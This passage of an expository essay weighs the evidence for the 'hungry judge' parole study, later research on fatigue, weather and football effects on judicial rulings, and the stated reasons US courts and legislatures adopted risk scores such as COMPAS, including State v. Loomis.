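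He also looked for effects of this size in a large review of social psychology. The closest in size were almost true by definition, such as the finding that personality traits are stable over time (1.76). The largest effect in research on law was that a jury's final verdict tends to be the one most jurors favoured at the start (1.62). People also commonly feel sluggish after lunch, yet that is when the Israeli judges were most generous.

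This is a strong argument against the headline number, but there are problems with calling the effect impossible. The number depends on the end of each session, where there are few cases. Over the first 80 per cent of cases, the fall is about 45 points, from 65 to 20 per cent, which gives a *d* of about 1.1. That is still very large, but well below the effects on Lakens's list that are true almost by definition.

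Here, *d* also measures the shift in rulings relative to the differences between cases, and the cases were very similar. Nearly all the prisoners had a rehabilitation programme, for example. If many cases are close calls, a modest increase in a judge's caution could change the rulings in a large share of them, especially when she can put a case off for a month with little consequence for herself. The same change in a surgeon or a driver might go unnoticed. This is speculative, but it means that a large *d* need not involve a collapse in the judge's abilities.

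Favourable rulings did become rarer during sessions. Lakens's argument that the effect is too large for any psychological mechanism to explain doesn't identify the cause, but it does make the explanations based on lawyers and time management more likely.

### Does a favourable ruling tire a judge more than a refusal?

Danziger and colleagues never tested their idea that depleted judges default to the status quo by refusing parole. Daljord and colleagues call this the status quo theory, and they noticed that it implies something nobody had checked. If granting parole depletes a judge more than refusing it, a judge who has granted several paroles in a session should be more depleted than one who has refused them all and, other things being equal, less likely to grant the next one.

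Their main model, fitted to the original rulings, is in outline:

log odds of a favourable ruling = the judge's usual leniency − 0.42 × (the case's number in the session) + 0.36 × (favourable rulings so far in the session) + effects of the prisoner's record

Once the model included these, the time spent in the session made practically no difference. The first number is negative, which is the familiar decline. If the theory were right, the second number would also be negative, but it is positive.

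If a prisoner would have had an even chance of a favourable ruling, and the judge hears one more case before his, his chance falls to about 40 per cent if she refuses that request but only to about 48 per cent if she grants it. Judges in the Israeli data therefore became stricter mainly after refusals, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

Danziger and colleagues had found the same pattern in all 15 of their published models. They used it to argue against a daily quota but did not discuss what it meant for depletion.

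Daljord and colleagues try to account for differences between judges. Suppose some judges grow strict quickly and others slowly. Late in a session, the slow ones will have made more favourable rulings and will also be more likely to rule favourably again. An analysis that treats all judges alike would then make it look as if one favourable ruling encourages the next. When they estimated separate effects for each of the eight judges, the average effect of earlier favourable rulings fell from 0.36 to 0.17, which suggests that part of the original figure came from differences between judges.

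The results for individual judges are mixed. The effect was positive for five judges and negative for three, but it was clearly different from zero for only two, both positive. Six judges showed the decline and recovery, and the other two showed no clear pattern. Only one judge fitted all the theory's predictions. Most of these estimates are imprecise because there are about 140 rulings per judge. Daljord and colleagues present them as exploratory, but reject the strict version of the theory, which holds that every judge becomes depleted in this way.

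A looser theory of fatigue is that deciding any case is tiring, whichever way it goes, and that tired judges rely more on first impressions. Daljord and colleagues accept that this would fit the data, but point out that such fatigue could just as well make judges more lenient. A theory compatible with both results is hard to test without information about the judges' mental states.

Their analysis also assumes that the order of cases was random. If it wasn't, the runs of similar rulings could have a more ordinary cause, because cases that arrive in batches, from the same prison or with the same lawyer, would tend to succeed or fail together. The runs are evidence against the depletion theory if the order was random, but otherwise they may not be evidence about the judges at all.

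### From doubts about the study to doubts about AI in court

Chatziathanasiou uses the objections of Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, Glöckner, and Lakens to argue that the study should not motivate the use of AI in law. His main complaint is that the study misdescribes the problem. Risk scores can be biased, they are often secret, and judges may trust them too much. Normally, we would weigh these drawbacks against the expected benefits. But if we believe that a prisoner's freedom depends on when the judge last ate, almost any more rational procedure seems legitimate and even urgent, and we can easily skip that comparison.

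The dispute over lawyers matters because the two explanations call for different remedies. If rulings became harsher late in a session because judges were tired, software might help, and so might more breaks. If they became harsher because the last prisoners had no lawyers, the obvious thing to try is giving them lawyers. A risk score would do little for a prisoner who loses because nobody argues his case, and it could make his position worse if he had no one to challenge it.

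Chatziathanasiou calls the broader danger "problem gerrymandering", after the practice of redrawing electoral districts to favour one party. Someone who wants a particular solution can pick evidence that makes the problem seem to fit it. This needn't be deliberate. The idea of the grumpy, hungry judge was popular long before 2011, and people are less careful with evidence that confirms what they already believe. The article by Bagaric and colleagues is a fair example, because its account of the study is one-sided.

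He also worries about trust in the courts. Judges need public support to keep their independence, which is under pressure in many countries, and he thinks even a casual mention of hungry judges can do damage if it makes the justice system look worse than it is. This seems to me the weakest part of his case.

His only example of harm is the German politicians, and he has no measurements of how such stories affect trust. His worry also doesn't justify keeping quiet about real defects, though he limits it to claims that lack reliable evidence.

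After reviewing the objections, Chatziathanasiou concludes that the results are not credible and that there is no hungry judge effect. His evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A simulation can show what pattern an untiring judge would leave if she could estimate the length of the next case. To show that time management caused the fall, we would also need evidence that the Israeli judges could make such estimates and that they avoided long cases before a break. Glöckner, on whose simulation Chatziathanasiou relies heavily, says that case order and depletion may still have affected the rulings. In his closing section, Chatziathanasiou himself writes only of strong doubts.

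Chatziathanasiou's argument about AI doesn't need the stronger claim. Anyone who cites the study as a reason to change how courts work has to show that the effect exists and is large enough to matter, and the 2011 reply leaves that unproven because it doesn't report the effect's size. He accepts that judges can be biased and that computer-based aids may be useful. He rejects only one piece of evidence for the argument from human error, which other evidence might still support.

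*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025), whose team includes two researchers from the 2011 study, found a similar but weaker decline in newly collected rulings from the same parole system. It reports that neither the presence of lawyers nor time management explains most of the decline. If this is right, fatigue or something like it does affect parole rulings, but by less than the famous graph suggests.

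## Later studies of fatigue and other irrelevant influences on judges

Neither side could settle the dispute over the 1,112 original rulings using those rulings alone. Since 2011, researchers have looked for the same pattern in other records from the same parole system and in records from courts where judges can't choose when to take their breaks. Other studies have tested whether judges are swayed by different irrelevant influences, such as hot weather and lost football games.

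### New rulings from the same parole system

Meier and colleagues collected another 2,360 Israeli case files by hand, from 2005, 2006 and 2008, and narrowed them to 804 rulings on new parole requests. They left out 779 cases that judges had postponed for administrative reasons. Critics had objected to the postponements in the 2011 data, but here the decline in approvals appeared both without the postponed cases and when the researchers counted them as refusals. Judges also postponed more cases late in a session.

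The judges granted about 60 per cent of requests at the start of a session and about 30 per cent far down the queue. Few cases came that late, and the typical case came fourth or fifth. After adjustment for the prisoner's record, each further place lowered the chance of parole by about 1.4 percentage points. The tenth prisoner's chance was about 12 points lower than the first's, and a 30-point drop would take some 22 places. Meier and colleagues suggest that the 2011 study found a steeper fall partly because of how it trimmed its sessions.

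Two of the four authors, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim, also co-wrote the 2011 study. The team signed a confidentiality agreement with the courts, so outsiders can't check the files. The new result is better evidence than the old one, but it isn't an independent replication.

The two papers also differ on how the queue was ordered. In 2011, Danziger and colleagues wrote that cases followed the order in which the lawyers arrived. In 2025, Meier and colleagues wrote that, according to officials, the Israel Prison Service set the order at random, though late vans or lawyers sometimes changed it. Both accounts may be partly true, but neither fully fits the new data. Only about 40 per cent of the prisoners had a lawyer, so the arrival of lawyers can't have fixed most of the queue. A purely random order doesn't fit either, because represented prisoners tended to come up early, as critics had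 argued in 2011. The first three prisoners in a session were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer than those who came later, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

Legal representation explains less of the gap than they thought, though. Among prisoners with similar records, those with a lawyer were 18 percentage points more likely to get parole. If an extra 17 in every 100 early prisoners had a lawyer, that would explain a gap of only about 3 points between early and later cases. The decline remained when Meier and colleagues reweighted the cases so that early and late prisoners had lawyers equally often, and when they looked at prisoners with and without lawyers separately. Of the 12 characteristics they checked, having a lawyer was the only one that clearly varied with a prisoner's place in the queue.

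They then tested Glöckner's time-management explanation. If judges saved long cases for after the break, hearings at the start of a session should be longer than those at the end, but the length of a hearing hardly changed with its place in the queue. The decline became smaller, but did not disappear, when they dropped the first three or the last three cases. Dropping the last five minutes of every session made little difference. This evidence against time management is stronger than the simulation's evidence for it because it comes from real hearings.

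Prisoners heard late might still have differed in ways nobody recorded, such as having more charges pending or less favourable expert reports. Meier and colleagues estimate that these hidden differences would have to be more than three times as important as the recorded ones to explain the whole decline. That is somewhat reassuring, but the estimate assumes that the recorded facts are a good guide to the unrecorded ones.

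#### Were the late refusals mistakes?

Unlike the 2011 team, Meier and colleagues know which prisoners later returned to prison, and they treat the order of hearings as a natural experiment. Prisoners heard earlier were granted early release more often. If the order is arbitrary, they should otherwise be as likely to reoffend as those heard later, so any difference in how many return to prison must come from the early release.

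Each further place in the queue raised a prisoner's chance of returning to prison by about one percentage point. The researchers conclude that early release reduces reoffending, which would make many of the late refusals mistakes. But their estimate is suspiciously large. It implies that parole cut the chance of returning to prison by 64 points for prisoners whose parole depended on their place in the queue, when only 42 per cent of all the prisoners in the data returned. The margin of error runs from about 13 points to more than 100.

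If riskier prisoners tended to come up later, the same result would appear without fatigue or any benefit from parole, because judges would refuse those prisoners more often and more of them would return to prison. The reoffending data can't show that the order of cases was arbitrary, and unless it was, they don't show that the late refusals were mistakes.

### Fixed meal breaks in an American court

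The best test of the meal break's effect comes from a court with fixed break times. In *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue*, Shroff and Vamvourellis (2022) studied 96,318 arraignments, the first hearings after arrest, in a large American city between 2010 and 2015. All 41 judges had handled at least 500 arraignments. They worked a day shift with lunch from 1 to 2:15 pm or an evening shift with dinner from 9:15 to 10:15 pm. Defendants came up roughly in the order of their arrest, and judges generally knew nothing about a case until it began, so they had little chance to save a long case for later.

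The judge had to decide whether to release the defendant without conditions, and did so in 58 per cent of cases. The usual alternative was bail. Only about 7 per cent of defendants who had to pay bail could do so at the hearing, so most of the others went to jail.

Raw release rates fell by almost 20 percentage points between 9 and 11 am, but the mix of charges, courtrooms and lawyers also changed during the morning. To adjust for this, Shroff and Vamvourellis modeled both when each kind of case came up and how judges decided it, then combined the two models so that the estimate holds if either is right. Most of the fall disappeared, leaving drops of about 6 points each between 10 am and 1 pm and between 6 pm and 9:15 pm. Release rates stayed flat after lunch and after dinner.

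The lunch break had no detectable effect. The release rate was 0.5 percentage points higher in the half hour after lunch than in the half hour before, with a margin of error from −2 to +3. In the original Israeli data, the rate rose from almost zero to 65 per cent after a break. The test at dinner was weaker because judges sometimes worked through dinner.

Shroff and Vamvourellis also tested whether judges drifted towards the easy option, which they took to be doing what the prosecutor asked. In the 39,157 cases for which they had the prosecutor's request, judges agreed with it about as often at the end of a session as at the beginning, and about as often before lunch as after it.

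These results are hard to explain with the mental depletion theory, because judges would have to tire during the morning, fail to recover over a long lunch, and then tire no further in the afternoon. The 6-point drop could reflect some other kind of fatigue, or differences between early and late defendants that were not in the records. Shroff and Vamvourellis lean towards fatigue as an explanation, because studies in other professions have found it, but they doubt the depletion theory. They did not know how long each hearing took, and they studied a single court system.

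They also found that, among cases with identical recorded characteristics, judges' release rates had a standard deviation of almost 10 percentage points. If the rates follow a bell curve, two judges picked at random would differ by about 11 points on average, nearly twice the effect of the hour.

### Traffic charges, bail and asylum

If fatigue affects judges anywhere, it should affect them in traffic court, where they hear many short cases in a morning. Vic Fleming, a judge in Arkansas, told Rahul Hemrajani and Tony Hobert that he usually gets through 75 cases before noon on a Wednesday, about as many as the US Supreme Court hears in a year. The first hearings the researchers watched lasted about a minute each. *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior* (Hemrajani and Hobert, 2024) uses the court's time stamps for Pulaski County in 2019 and 2020, when 16,513 charges reached a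 hearing.

At these first hearings, a judge's chance of dismissing a charge fell from about 30 per cent at the start of a session to under 18 per cent at the end, or about 3 percentage points an hour. One sentence in the paper's conclusion reverses the direction, but the results are clear. Before adjustment, judges dismissed about 14 per cent of charges late in the morning, 28 per cent just after lunch and 13 per cent later in the afternoon, so the dismissal rate does seem to recover after a break here. The time of day made no difference to trials, which take an hour or two, or to the size of fines.

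Hemrajani and Hobert expected this contrast because first hearings are quick and matter less. A driver who fails to get a charge dismissed can still fight it at trial. But the study had only 1,793 charges at trial, so a small effect there would be easy to miss. Court staff told the researchers that the order of cases was random, but clerks called drivers in the order they had processed them. If organised drivers arrived early with proof of insurance, they would be first in the queue and more likely to succeed. The researchers controlled for the type of charge and whether the driver had a lawyer, but not for how prepared the driver was.

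In a smaller study, *Tired Judges?*, Torres and Williams (2022) observed two judges in 284 bail hearings in two New Jersey jurisdictions and measured fatigue by the order of cases and the length of the session. They report that fatigue affected the amount of bail both judges set and made one of them engage less with the hearings. According to Shroff and Vamvourellis, the study found no sign that fatigue affected how often the judges departed from prosecutors' recommendations. With only two judges, it is hard to tell whether the results reflect a general tendency or individual habits.

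Asylum judges seem to show the opposite pattern. *Motivational Drivers for Serial Position Effects in High-Stakes Legal Decisions* (Plonsky, Chen and colleagues, 2023) analysed 386,109 decisions by US immigration judges and 20,796 jury verdicts from eighteenth-century London. In both sets, decisions became more lenient as the sequence went on, and the effect persisted over breaks. It was stronger among more experienced decision makers.

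Their explanation is that people want to be consistent, or at least to appear so. With each ruling, a judge has more past decisions that the next one might contradict. A judge who fears being seen as inconsistent may therefore favour the side more likely to challenge the ruling. In an asylum case, that is presumably the applicant, who can appeal against a refusal. A rest should reduce fatigue but would not necessarily weaken this motive.

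The asylum result undermines any general claim that judges get harsher as they work through their cases, but it doesn't refute the Israeli result. According to Meier and colleagues, who discuss an earlier version of the asylum study, asylum judges decide at most five cases a day, which leaves little time to tire. Still, fatigue doesn't explain why those judges became more lenient, so the theory explains less than its popularity suggests.

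### Weather, football and sleep

People who argue that fatigue affects judges' decisions often list other irrelevant influences too. Of these, researchers have examined the weather most closely. In 2019, the economists Anthony Heyes and Soodeh Saberian reported that US immigration judges granted asylum less often on hot days. In about 207,000 cases from 2000 to 2004, a 10°F (5.6°C) rise in temperature lowered the success rate by about 1.1 percentage points, even though the hearings took place in air-conditioned buildings.

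The result passed several sensible checks. For example, it vanished when Heyes and Saberian used the temperature from the day before or after. But Spamann (2022), in *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"*, found errors in the data. Seven courts had weather or pollution readings from distant cities. The court in Arlington, Virginia, for instance, had readings from Arlington, Texas. The daily averages covered the wrong hours because they were based on Greenwich time. The original study also counted cases that applicants had withdrawn or abandoned, about 27 per cent of the total, as refusals. When Spamann corrected these errors, the effect shrank to about 0.4 points, with a margin of error that easily included zero.

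He then extended the data to cover 1990 to 2019. In 606,754 decisions, the asylum grant rate was 0.3 percentage points higher for each additional 10°F, which is again hard to distinguish from zero. He also found no effect of temperature in 471,897 sentencing decisions by federal judges. Evans and Siminski (2021) had already studied 2.8 million criminal cases in New South Wales, Australia, and found that most of the effects of temperature were precisely zero.

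Heyes and Saberian (2022), in *Correction to "Temperature and Decisions"*, acknowledged errors but maintained that their main results were "qualitatively unchanged". This held only because they now excluded Chinese applicants, about a quarter of the cases. Many Chinese applicants had applied under a special rule for people fleeing forced abortion or sterilisation, and Heyes and Saberian argued that judges decided these claims by different criteria.

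David Roodman, an economist at the funder Open Philanthropy, reviewed the dispute in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)* (Roodman, 2025) and found the exclusion hard to defend. If the special rule had left judges little discretion, they should have granted asylum to Chinese applicants at similar rates. But he cites an earlier analysis of Chinese applicants' cases from the fiscal years 1999 to 2005, in which one judge never granted asylum and another granted it 90 per cent of the time. When he ran Heyes and Saberian's analysis on the Chinese applicants alone, hot days appeared to make judges much more generous, which nobody had predicted.

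He also checked their finding that California's parole board released fewer prisoners on hot days. In the corrected data for 2012 to 2015, the effect was about 3.6 points for each 10°F. Roodman obtained the board's records for 2016 to 2019 and found an effect of 0.4 points, well within the margin of error.

Roodman concluded that the only plausible explanation for all these results was "filtration", his term for the many ways, often innocent, in which striking results get published and dull ones don't. The original study included six weather variables and three for air pollution, and related work by the same authors had focused on pollution and treated temperature as a control. With nine variables, one may well look important by chance. Roodman also notes that Spamann's comment was probably published partly because it found no effect, and that studies from Texas and India agree with Heyes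 and Saberian, though nobody has examined those as closely. In Texas, judges dismissed fewer cases on days above 90°F. Heat could still have a small effect in some courts, but the asylum study is no longer much evidence for it.

#### Upset losses

The football finding has held up better, partly because fewer people seem to have tested it. *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles* (Eren and Mocan, 2018) compared sentences from every juvenile court decision in one American state from 1996 to 2012 with the results of a prominent college football team. Judges gave longer sentences in the week after the team lost a game it was expected to win. Unexpected wins made no difference, and neither did losses in games expected to be close.

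The extra punishment fell mainly on Black defendants. Eren and Mocan also report a larger effect among judges with bachelor's degrees from the team's university, as one would expect if disappointment were the cause. Such a specific pattern is unlikely to arise by chance.

The size of the effect is harder to judge. Improbable Research's *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles [study]* (2022) quotes the researchers' estimate that each upset loss by Louisiana State University's team added more than 1,332 days of punishment. That figure is a total for juveniles across the state and includes probation, so it doesn't mean any one child's punishment was years longer. The extra jail time for felonies totaled 159 days.

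No independent reanalysis of the football study seems to have appeared. The temperature study was published in the same journal, the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics*, and also passed its authors' own checks. Its problems emerged only when someone else went through the data. Until someone does the same for the football study, the effect it reports is a plausible finding from one team of researchers about one state.

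#### Sleepy judges

The evidence on sleep is weaker. In 2017, Cho, Barnes and Guanara used the change to daylight saving time, when people lose sleep, to argue that tired judges punish more harshly. Spamann replied the following year in "Are Sleepy Punishers Really Harsh Punishers?", and in his 2022 comment he lists the claim among the supposed influences on judges that have turned out to be spurious.

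Researchers still cite findings that have been refuted or disputed. In 2025, Meier and colleagues cited the sleep, football and temperature studies together as evidence that judges rule more harshly when they are tired or in a bad mood, and did not mention Spamann's replies in their main text. A long list of such citations can look like many separate pieces of evidence when several of the findings have not held up.

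### How big, in which direction and why

The estimates are easier to compare side by side. The figures for temperature are for a day 10°F warmer.

| Study | Rulings | Influence | Estimated change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Danziger and colleagues | 1,112 by Israeli parole boards | Place in session | Favourable rulings from 65% to almost 0 |
| Meier and colleagues | 804 Israeli parole requests | Place in session | Parole from about 60% to 30%; 1.4 points per place after adjustment |
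| Shroff and Vamvourellis | 96,318 US arraignments | Time in session | Release down 6 points before lunch and before dinner; flat after both |
| Hemrajani and Hobert | 16,513 Arkansas traffic charges | Time in session | Dismissals down about 12 points at first hearings; no change at trials |
| Torres and Williams | 284 New Jersey bail hearings | Case order and session length | Bail amounts affected for both judges |
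| Plonsky and colleagues | 386,109 US asylum decisions | Place in sequence | More lenient later, even after breaks |
| Heyes and Saberian | 82,872 US asylum decisions, without Chinese applicants | Temperature | Grants down 1 point |
| Spamann | 606,754 US asylum decisions | Temperature | Grants up 0.3 points, close to zero |
| Spamann | 471,897 US federal sentences | Temperature | Chance of prison up 0.1 points, close to zero |
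| Evans and Siminski | 2.8 million criminal cases in New South Wales | Temperature | Mostly zero |
| Eren and Mocan | All juvenile cases in one US state, 1996–2012 | Upset football loss | Longer sentences for a week |

The effect tends to be smaller in studies of more rulings. This may be partly because courts differ, since Israeli parole boards and Arkansas traffic courts work unusually fast. But small studies also produce more extreme results by chance, and journals are more likely to publish those.

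The effect is therefore probably modest. In a busy court, a case heard late in a session may be 5 to 10 percentage points less likely to succeed than the same case heard early, and in many courts there may be no difference. The Israeli parole boards could be a real exception, with a gap of 20 or 30 points in their longest sessions, but only one group of researchers has the data. Even a gap of 6 points matters, because it means that about six more of every 100 similar defendants would face bail or other restrictions at one o'clock than at ten.

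The direction of the effect depends on the court. Parole boards, arraignment judges and traffic judges became less generous, while asylum judges became more generous. The theory that tired judges take the easy option fits the first group if refusing parole, setting bail and upholding a ticket are the easy options, but a researcher can nearly always find a reason to call the observed outcome easy. The arraignment study is the fairest test because Shroff and Vamvourellis defined the easy option as agreeing with the prosecutor and then found no drift towards it.

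There is almost no evidence that hunger caused these effects. None of the studies measured it, and the one court with fixed mealtimes and a large sample showed no improvement after lunch. Fatigue from deciding many cases is a reasonable guess for the Israeli and Arkansas results, though hidden differences between early and late cases are the main alternative explanation. Meier and colleagues suggest that compulsory breaks might prevent such effects. Breaks are inexpensive and probably worth trying in Israel, but the American arraignment data give no reason to expect much benefit in those courts.

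Differences between judges support the argument from human error better than time-of-day effects do. At arraignment, they were almost twice as large as the effect of the hour. In asylum cases, according to Spamann, the gap between judges at the 25th and 75th percentiles is more than 20 points after adjustment for the kind of case. Which judge hears the case matters far more to an applicant than an hour's delay. These differences are evidence that judges are inconsistent, but they don't show which judges are right.

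A court could learn more about fatigue from a simple experiment than from further debate over old case records. It could randomize the order of cases each morning, vary the time of the break, and record when each hearing starts and ends. Most courts do not currently record these times, which is why Hemrajani and Hobert recommend that all courts do so.

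## The reasons courts and legislatures gave for adopting risk scores

The people who brought tools such as COMPAS into court said at the time that they did so mainly because prisons were full and expensive to run and rates of reoffending were high. They did not cite the hungry judge effect, although it is widely claimed online to be the usual motive. Doubts about the hungry judge study therefore matter less than they would if it were the reason courts use risk scores.

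### Scores older than the study

In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a points system for predicting success on parole in Illinois. According to *Reallocating Justice Resources*, a report from the Vera Institute of Justice, New York City began using an early statistical assessment for pretrial release in the 1960s. Parole boards across the United States adopted simple versions about a decade later.

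Sources give different years for when COMPAS began. The year is 1998 in Northpointe's manual and 1996 in equivant's *Behind-the-Scenes*, a company article about the tool's successor. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's fact sheet *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)* gives 2004. Even the latest date is seven years before the Israeli study.

Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose COMPAS for the whole state in 2012, and New Jersey turned to risk scores in 2014. Officials in both states could have read about the hungry judges study in the newspapers by then, so we need to look at the reasons they gave, as well as the dates, to judge whether it influenced them.

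### Prison beds in Virginia

In 1994 Virginia's legislature abolished parole and lengthened prison terms for violent offenders. Legislators worried that this would fill the prisons and increase spending, so they asked a new sentencing commission whether 25 per cent of nonviolent offenders could safely be given punishments other than prison. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, required the commission to develop an instrument for choosing them by predicting a felon's relative risk of becoming "a threat to public safety".

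*Offender Risk Assessment in Virginia* (Ostrom, Kleiman and colleagues, 2002) describes how the commission built its risk score. The commission took the records of 2,013 fraud, drug and theft offenders who left prison or jail in 1991 and 1992, and checked which of them had a new felony conviction by the end of 1995. The score used eleven facts about the offender, the crime and earlier convictions. The tool applied only to fraud, drug and theft offenders for whom the state's sentencing guidelines already recommended prison or jail. It recommended an alternative to prison or jail for those who scored nine points or fewer, but the judge could refuse.

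The commission chose a cut-off of nine because it would divert the 25 per cent the legislature had asked for. In the original sample, people who scored nine or lower had on average a 12 per cent chance of a new felony conviction within three years. The legislature had set the share of people to divert before anyone was scored, and the score's purpose was to pick the safest people rather than to correct judges.

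The commission had to make moral choices too. Race predicted reconviction, but the commission left it out because it saw race as a stand-in for social and economic disadvantage. It kept sex, age, employment and marital status. An unemployed, unmarried man under 20 started with nine points, and one more point meant he was not recommended for an alternative sentence. Judges and probation officers objected that these young men most needed the services that came with such a sentence.

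Ostrom and colleagues evaluated a pilot in six of Virginia's 31 court circuits and recommended extending the tool statewide once the state's sentencing commission had rechecked its factors. Money was a large part of their case. They estimated a net benefit of $1.2 million, although the state gained $3.1 million while local governments, which ran many of the alternatives to incarceration, lost $1.7 million. Some years later, a commission report still described the benefit as "freeing up scarce prison beds" for more dangerous offenders.

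The argument from human error appears in the Virginia evaluation, nine years before the hungry judge study. Ostrom and colleagues cite the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared experts' judgments with statistical predictions, and conclude from the research he began that statistics predict better. They also note critics' complaint that judges without guidelines gave very different sentences for the same offence and record. Ostrom and colleagues use both points to defend the choice of a statistical method, and they don't mention judges' tiredness.

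### The chief justices and Kentucky

The most influential endorsement of risk scores by American judges was the Conference of Chief Justices' *In Support of Sentencing Practices that Promote Public Safety and Reduce Recidivism* (August 2007). The state chief justices observed that reoffending had kept rising even though the country was imprisoning more people and spending more on imprisonment. They said the best research had shown that validated tools for assessing offenders' risks and needs were "critical in reducing recidivism".

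Risk scores are supposed to help an agency concentrate supervision and treatment on the people most likely to reoffend, and keep low-risk offenders out of prison, where they would mix with more serious ones. The American Bar Association warned, in a passage the Wisconsin Supreme Court later cited, that this mixing may make low-risk offenders more likely to reoffend.

In the same month, *Evidence-Based Practice to Reduce Recidivism* (Warren, 2007), a paper on what this research meant for state courts, reported a 2006 survey that asked the chief justices what most troubled trial judges who heard felony cases. Among the top concerns were high reoffending, ineffective probation, and rules that limited judges' discretion. Judges who wanted more freedom in sentencing were presumably not very worried about their own judgment.

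The Conference of Chief Justices returned to the subject on 3 August 2011. In *In Support of the Guiding Principles on Using Risk and Needs Assessment* (2011), it asked that judges have risk information when deciding how to manage offenders. It again cited only research on reoffending, although the hungry judge study had appeared less than four months earlier.

Nobody could have cited the study in support of Kentucky's law, which Governor Steve Beshear signed on 3 March 2011, the month before the study came out. The Pew Center on the States' *2011 Kentucky Reforms Cut Recidivism, Costs* (2011) gives the reasons for the law. Kentucky's prison population had grown by 45 per cent in ten years, compared with 13 per cent nationally, and annual spending on corrections had risen from $140 million to $440 million in twenty years. State officials expected the law to save $422 million over the next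 decade and to cut the number of prisoners by more than 3,000.

The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to the criminal justice system* requires sentencing judges, starting in July 2013, to consider a defendant's risk and needs assessment and how a sentence is likely to affect reoffending. Other provisions brought risk assessment into decisions about bail and parole.

Kentucky's reformers thought sentencing had gone wrong. Courts there sent 57 per cent of convicted felons to prison in 2009, compared with 41 per cent nationally in 2006. The reformers attributed this to state policy, and risk assessment was one of about thirty measures in the law. Several others cut or rewrote the penalties for drug offences.

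The agreement among these documents means less than it seems to, because some of the same organisations were behind them. Pew advised the Kentucky task force that designed the reforms, and it helped fund the working group whose principles the chief justices endorsed in 2011. The Crime and Justice Institute, for which Warren wrote his paper, was one of Pew's partners in Kentucky. The documents' shared emphasis on cost and reoffending may partly reflect one well-organised campaign. But that campaign was about prisons, and it was under way before the study of hungry judges was published.

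### Replacing money bail

Reformers also wanted risk scores to give judges a basis other than money for deciding whom to release before trial. Many American courts set a sum that a defendant must pay to leave jail, so a dangerous defendant with money can go home while a harmless one without it stays.

In its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020), the Pretrial Justice Institute, a Baltimore nonprofit that had promoted the tools for years, wrote that it had believed they would reduce jail populations and racial disparities and make communities safer. It had also expected the data to show that most released defendants return to court without a new arrest, which would weaken the case for money bail.

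The institute also wanted a tool that was "consistent from day to day, courtroom to courtroom". This is the stated reason closest to the hungry judge argument, because it concerns inconsistency both within one judge's decisions and between judges. But consistency was only one of the institute's reasons, and it doesn't mention fatigue or meal breaks.

The concern about racial disparities is also partly a claim about human error. The Appeal's *Criminal Justice Group Drops Support for Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* describes the tools as an attempt to reduce both jailing before trial and racial bias in the courts. *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, a 2019 brief, likewise describes the tools' designers and promoters as typically having a deep interest in civil rights. These reformers distrusted judges' decisions, but they objected to the unfair treatment of Black and poor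 defendants, which would be a problem whatever time of day a judge ruled.

New Jersey's legislature passed bail reform in 2014, and the state largely stopped using money bail in 2017. *Pretrial Justice Institute Reverses Course, Now Opposes Use of Risk Assessments* (2020), a post on a blog hostile to bail reform, says the state adopted risk scores partly at the institute's urging. New Jersey uses the Public Safety Assessment, which the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a private philanthropy, launched in 2013.

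The public argument over that tool was also about money. In a Law360 article, its defenders answered an executive of the American Bail Coalition, which represents the bail industry. They pointed out that the tool leaves out postcodes, education and home ownership, and compared it with the system the coalition wanted to keep, in which release depends on what a defendant can pay.

### What Wisconsin's court wanted from COMPAS

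COMPAS was mainly a management tool for prisons and probation offices. In its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS*, the vendor, Northpointe, promises a quick, well-organised assessment for "overloaded and crowded criminal justice systems". A probation office, for example, could give everyone a short assessment and save the full questionnaire for people at moderate or high risk. As evidence that statistics predict better than people, the guide cites two reviews from 2000. Northpointe published this edition in August 2012, more than a year after the Israeli study, but the guide's long bibliography omits the study.

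The Wisconsin Supreme Court explained in *State v. Loomis* why it wanted judges to see risk scores. It began with the chief justices' 2007 resolution and the need to reduce reoffending. It then wrote that decisions about treatment and the length of supervision had often depended on "a judge's intuition or a correctional officer's standard practice", and repeated its earlier warning against conclusions about human nature that merely seem right at the moment. The court used this mild form of the argument from human error to support giving judges more information. Its opinion does not mention fatigue or the hungry judge study.

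Loomis had received six years in prison followed by five under supervision. He argued that the score violated his right to due process, meaning fair legal procedure, because its method was secret, because it was based on the behaviour of a group, and because it took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that the score could take sex into account because men and women reoffend at different rates, so a tool that ignored sex would give inaccurate scores for both.

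But the argument about groups led to a further limit. Besides barring judges from using a score to decide on prison or its length, the court said that a score may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision. It also ordered that any presentence report with a COMPAS score include written warnings:

- The vendor has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
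- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet checked it on Wisconsin's population. Such tools also need constant monitoring and updating.
- Northpointe designed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

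Wisconsin's corrections department tells its staff that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will get a medium or high violence score even if he has never committed a violent offence.

These warnings give a judge reasons for caution but don't help her decide how much weight a score deserves. They don't include how often people with high scores reoffend or how often the tool is wrong. The court allowed for changes to the list as new research appeared.

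Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it, since relying on it would violate due process. An appeal court would probably struggle to tell the difference unless the sentencing judge said that the score changed her mind.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also revealed that the court knew little about how COMPAS worked. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides about it at the hearing and got few answers, yet the court had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief explaining it.

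### Who still supports the tools

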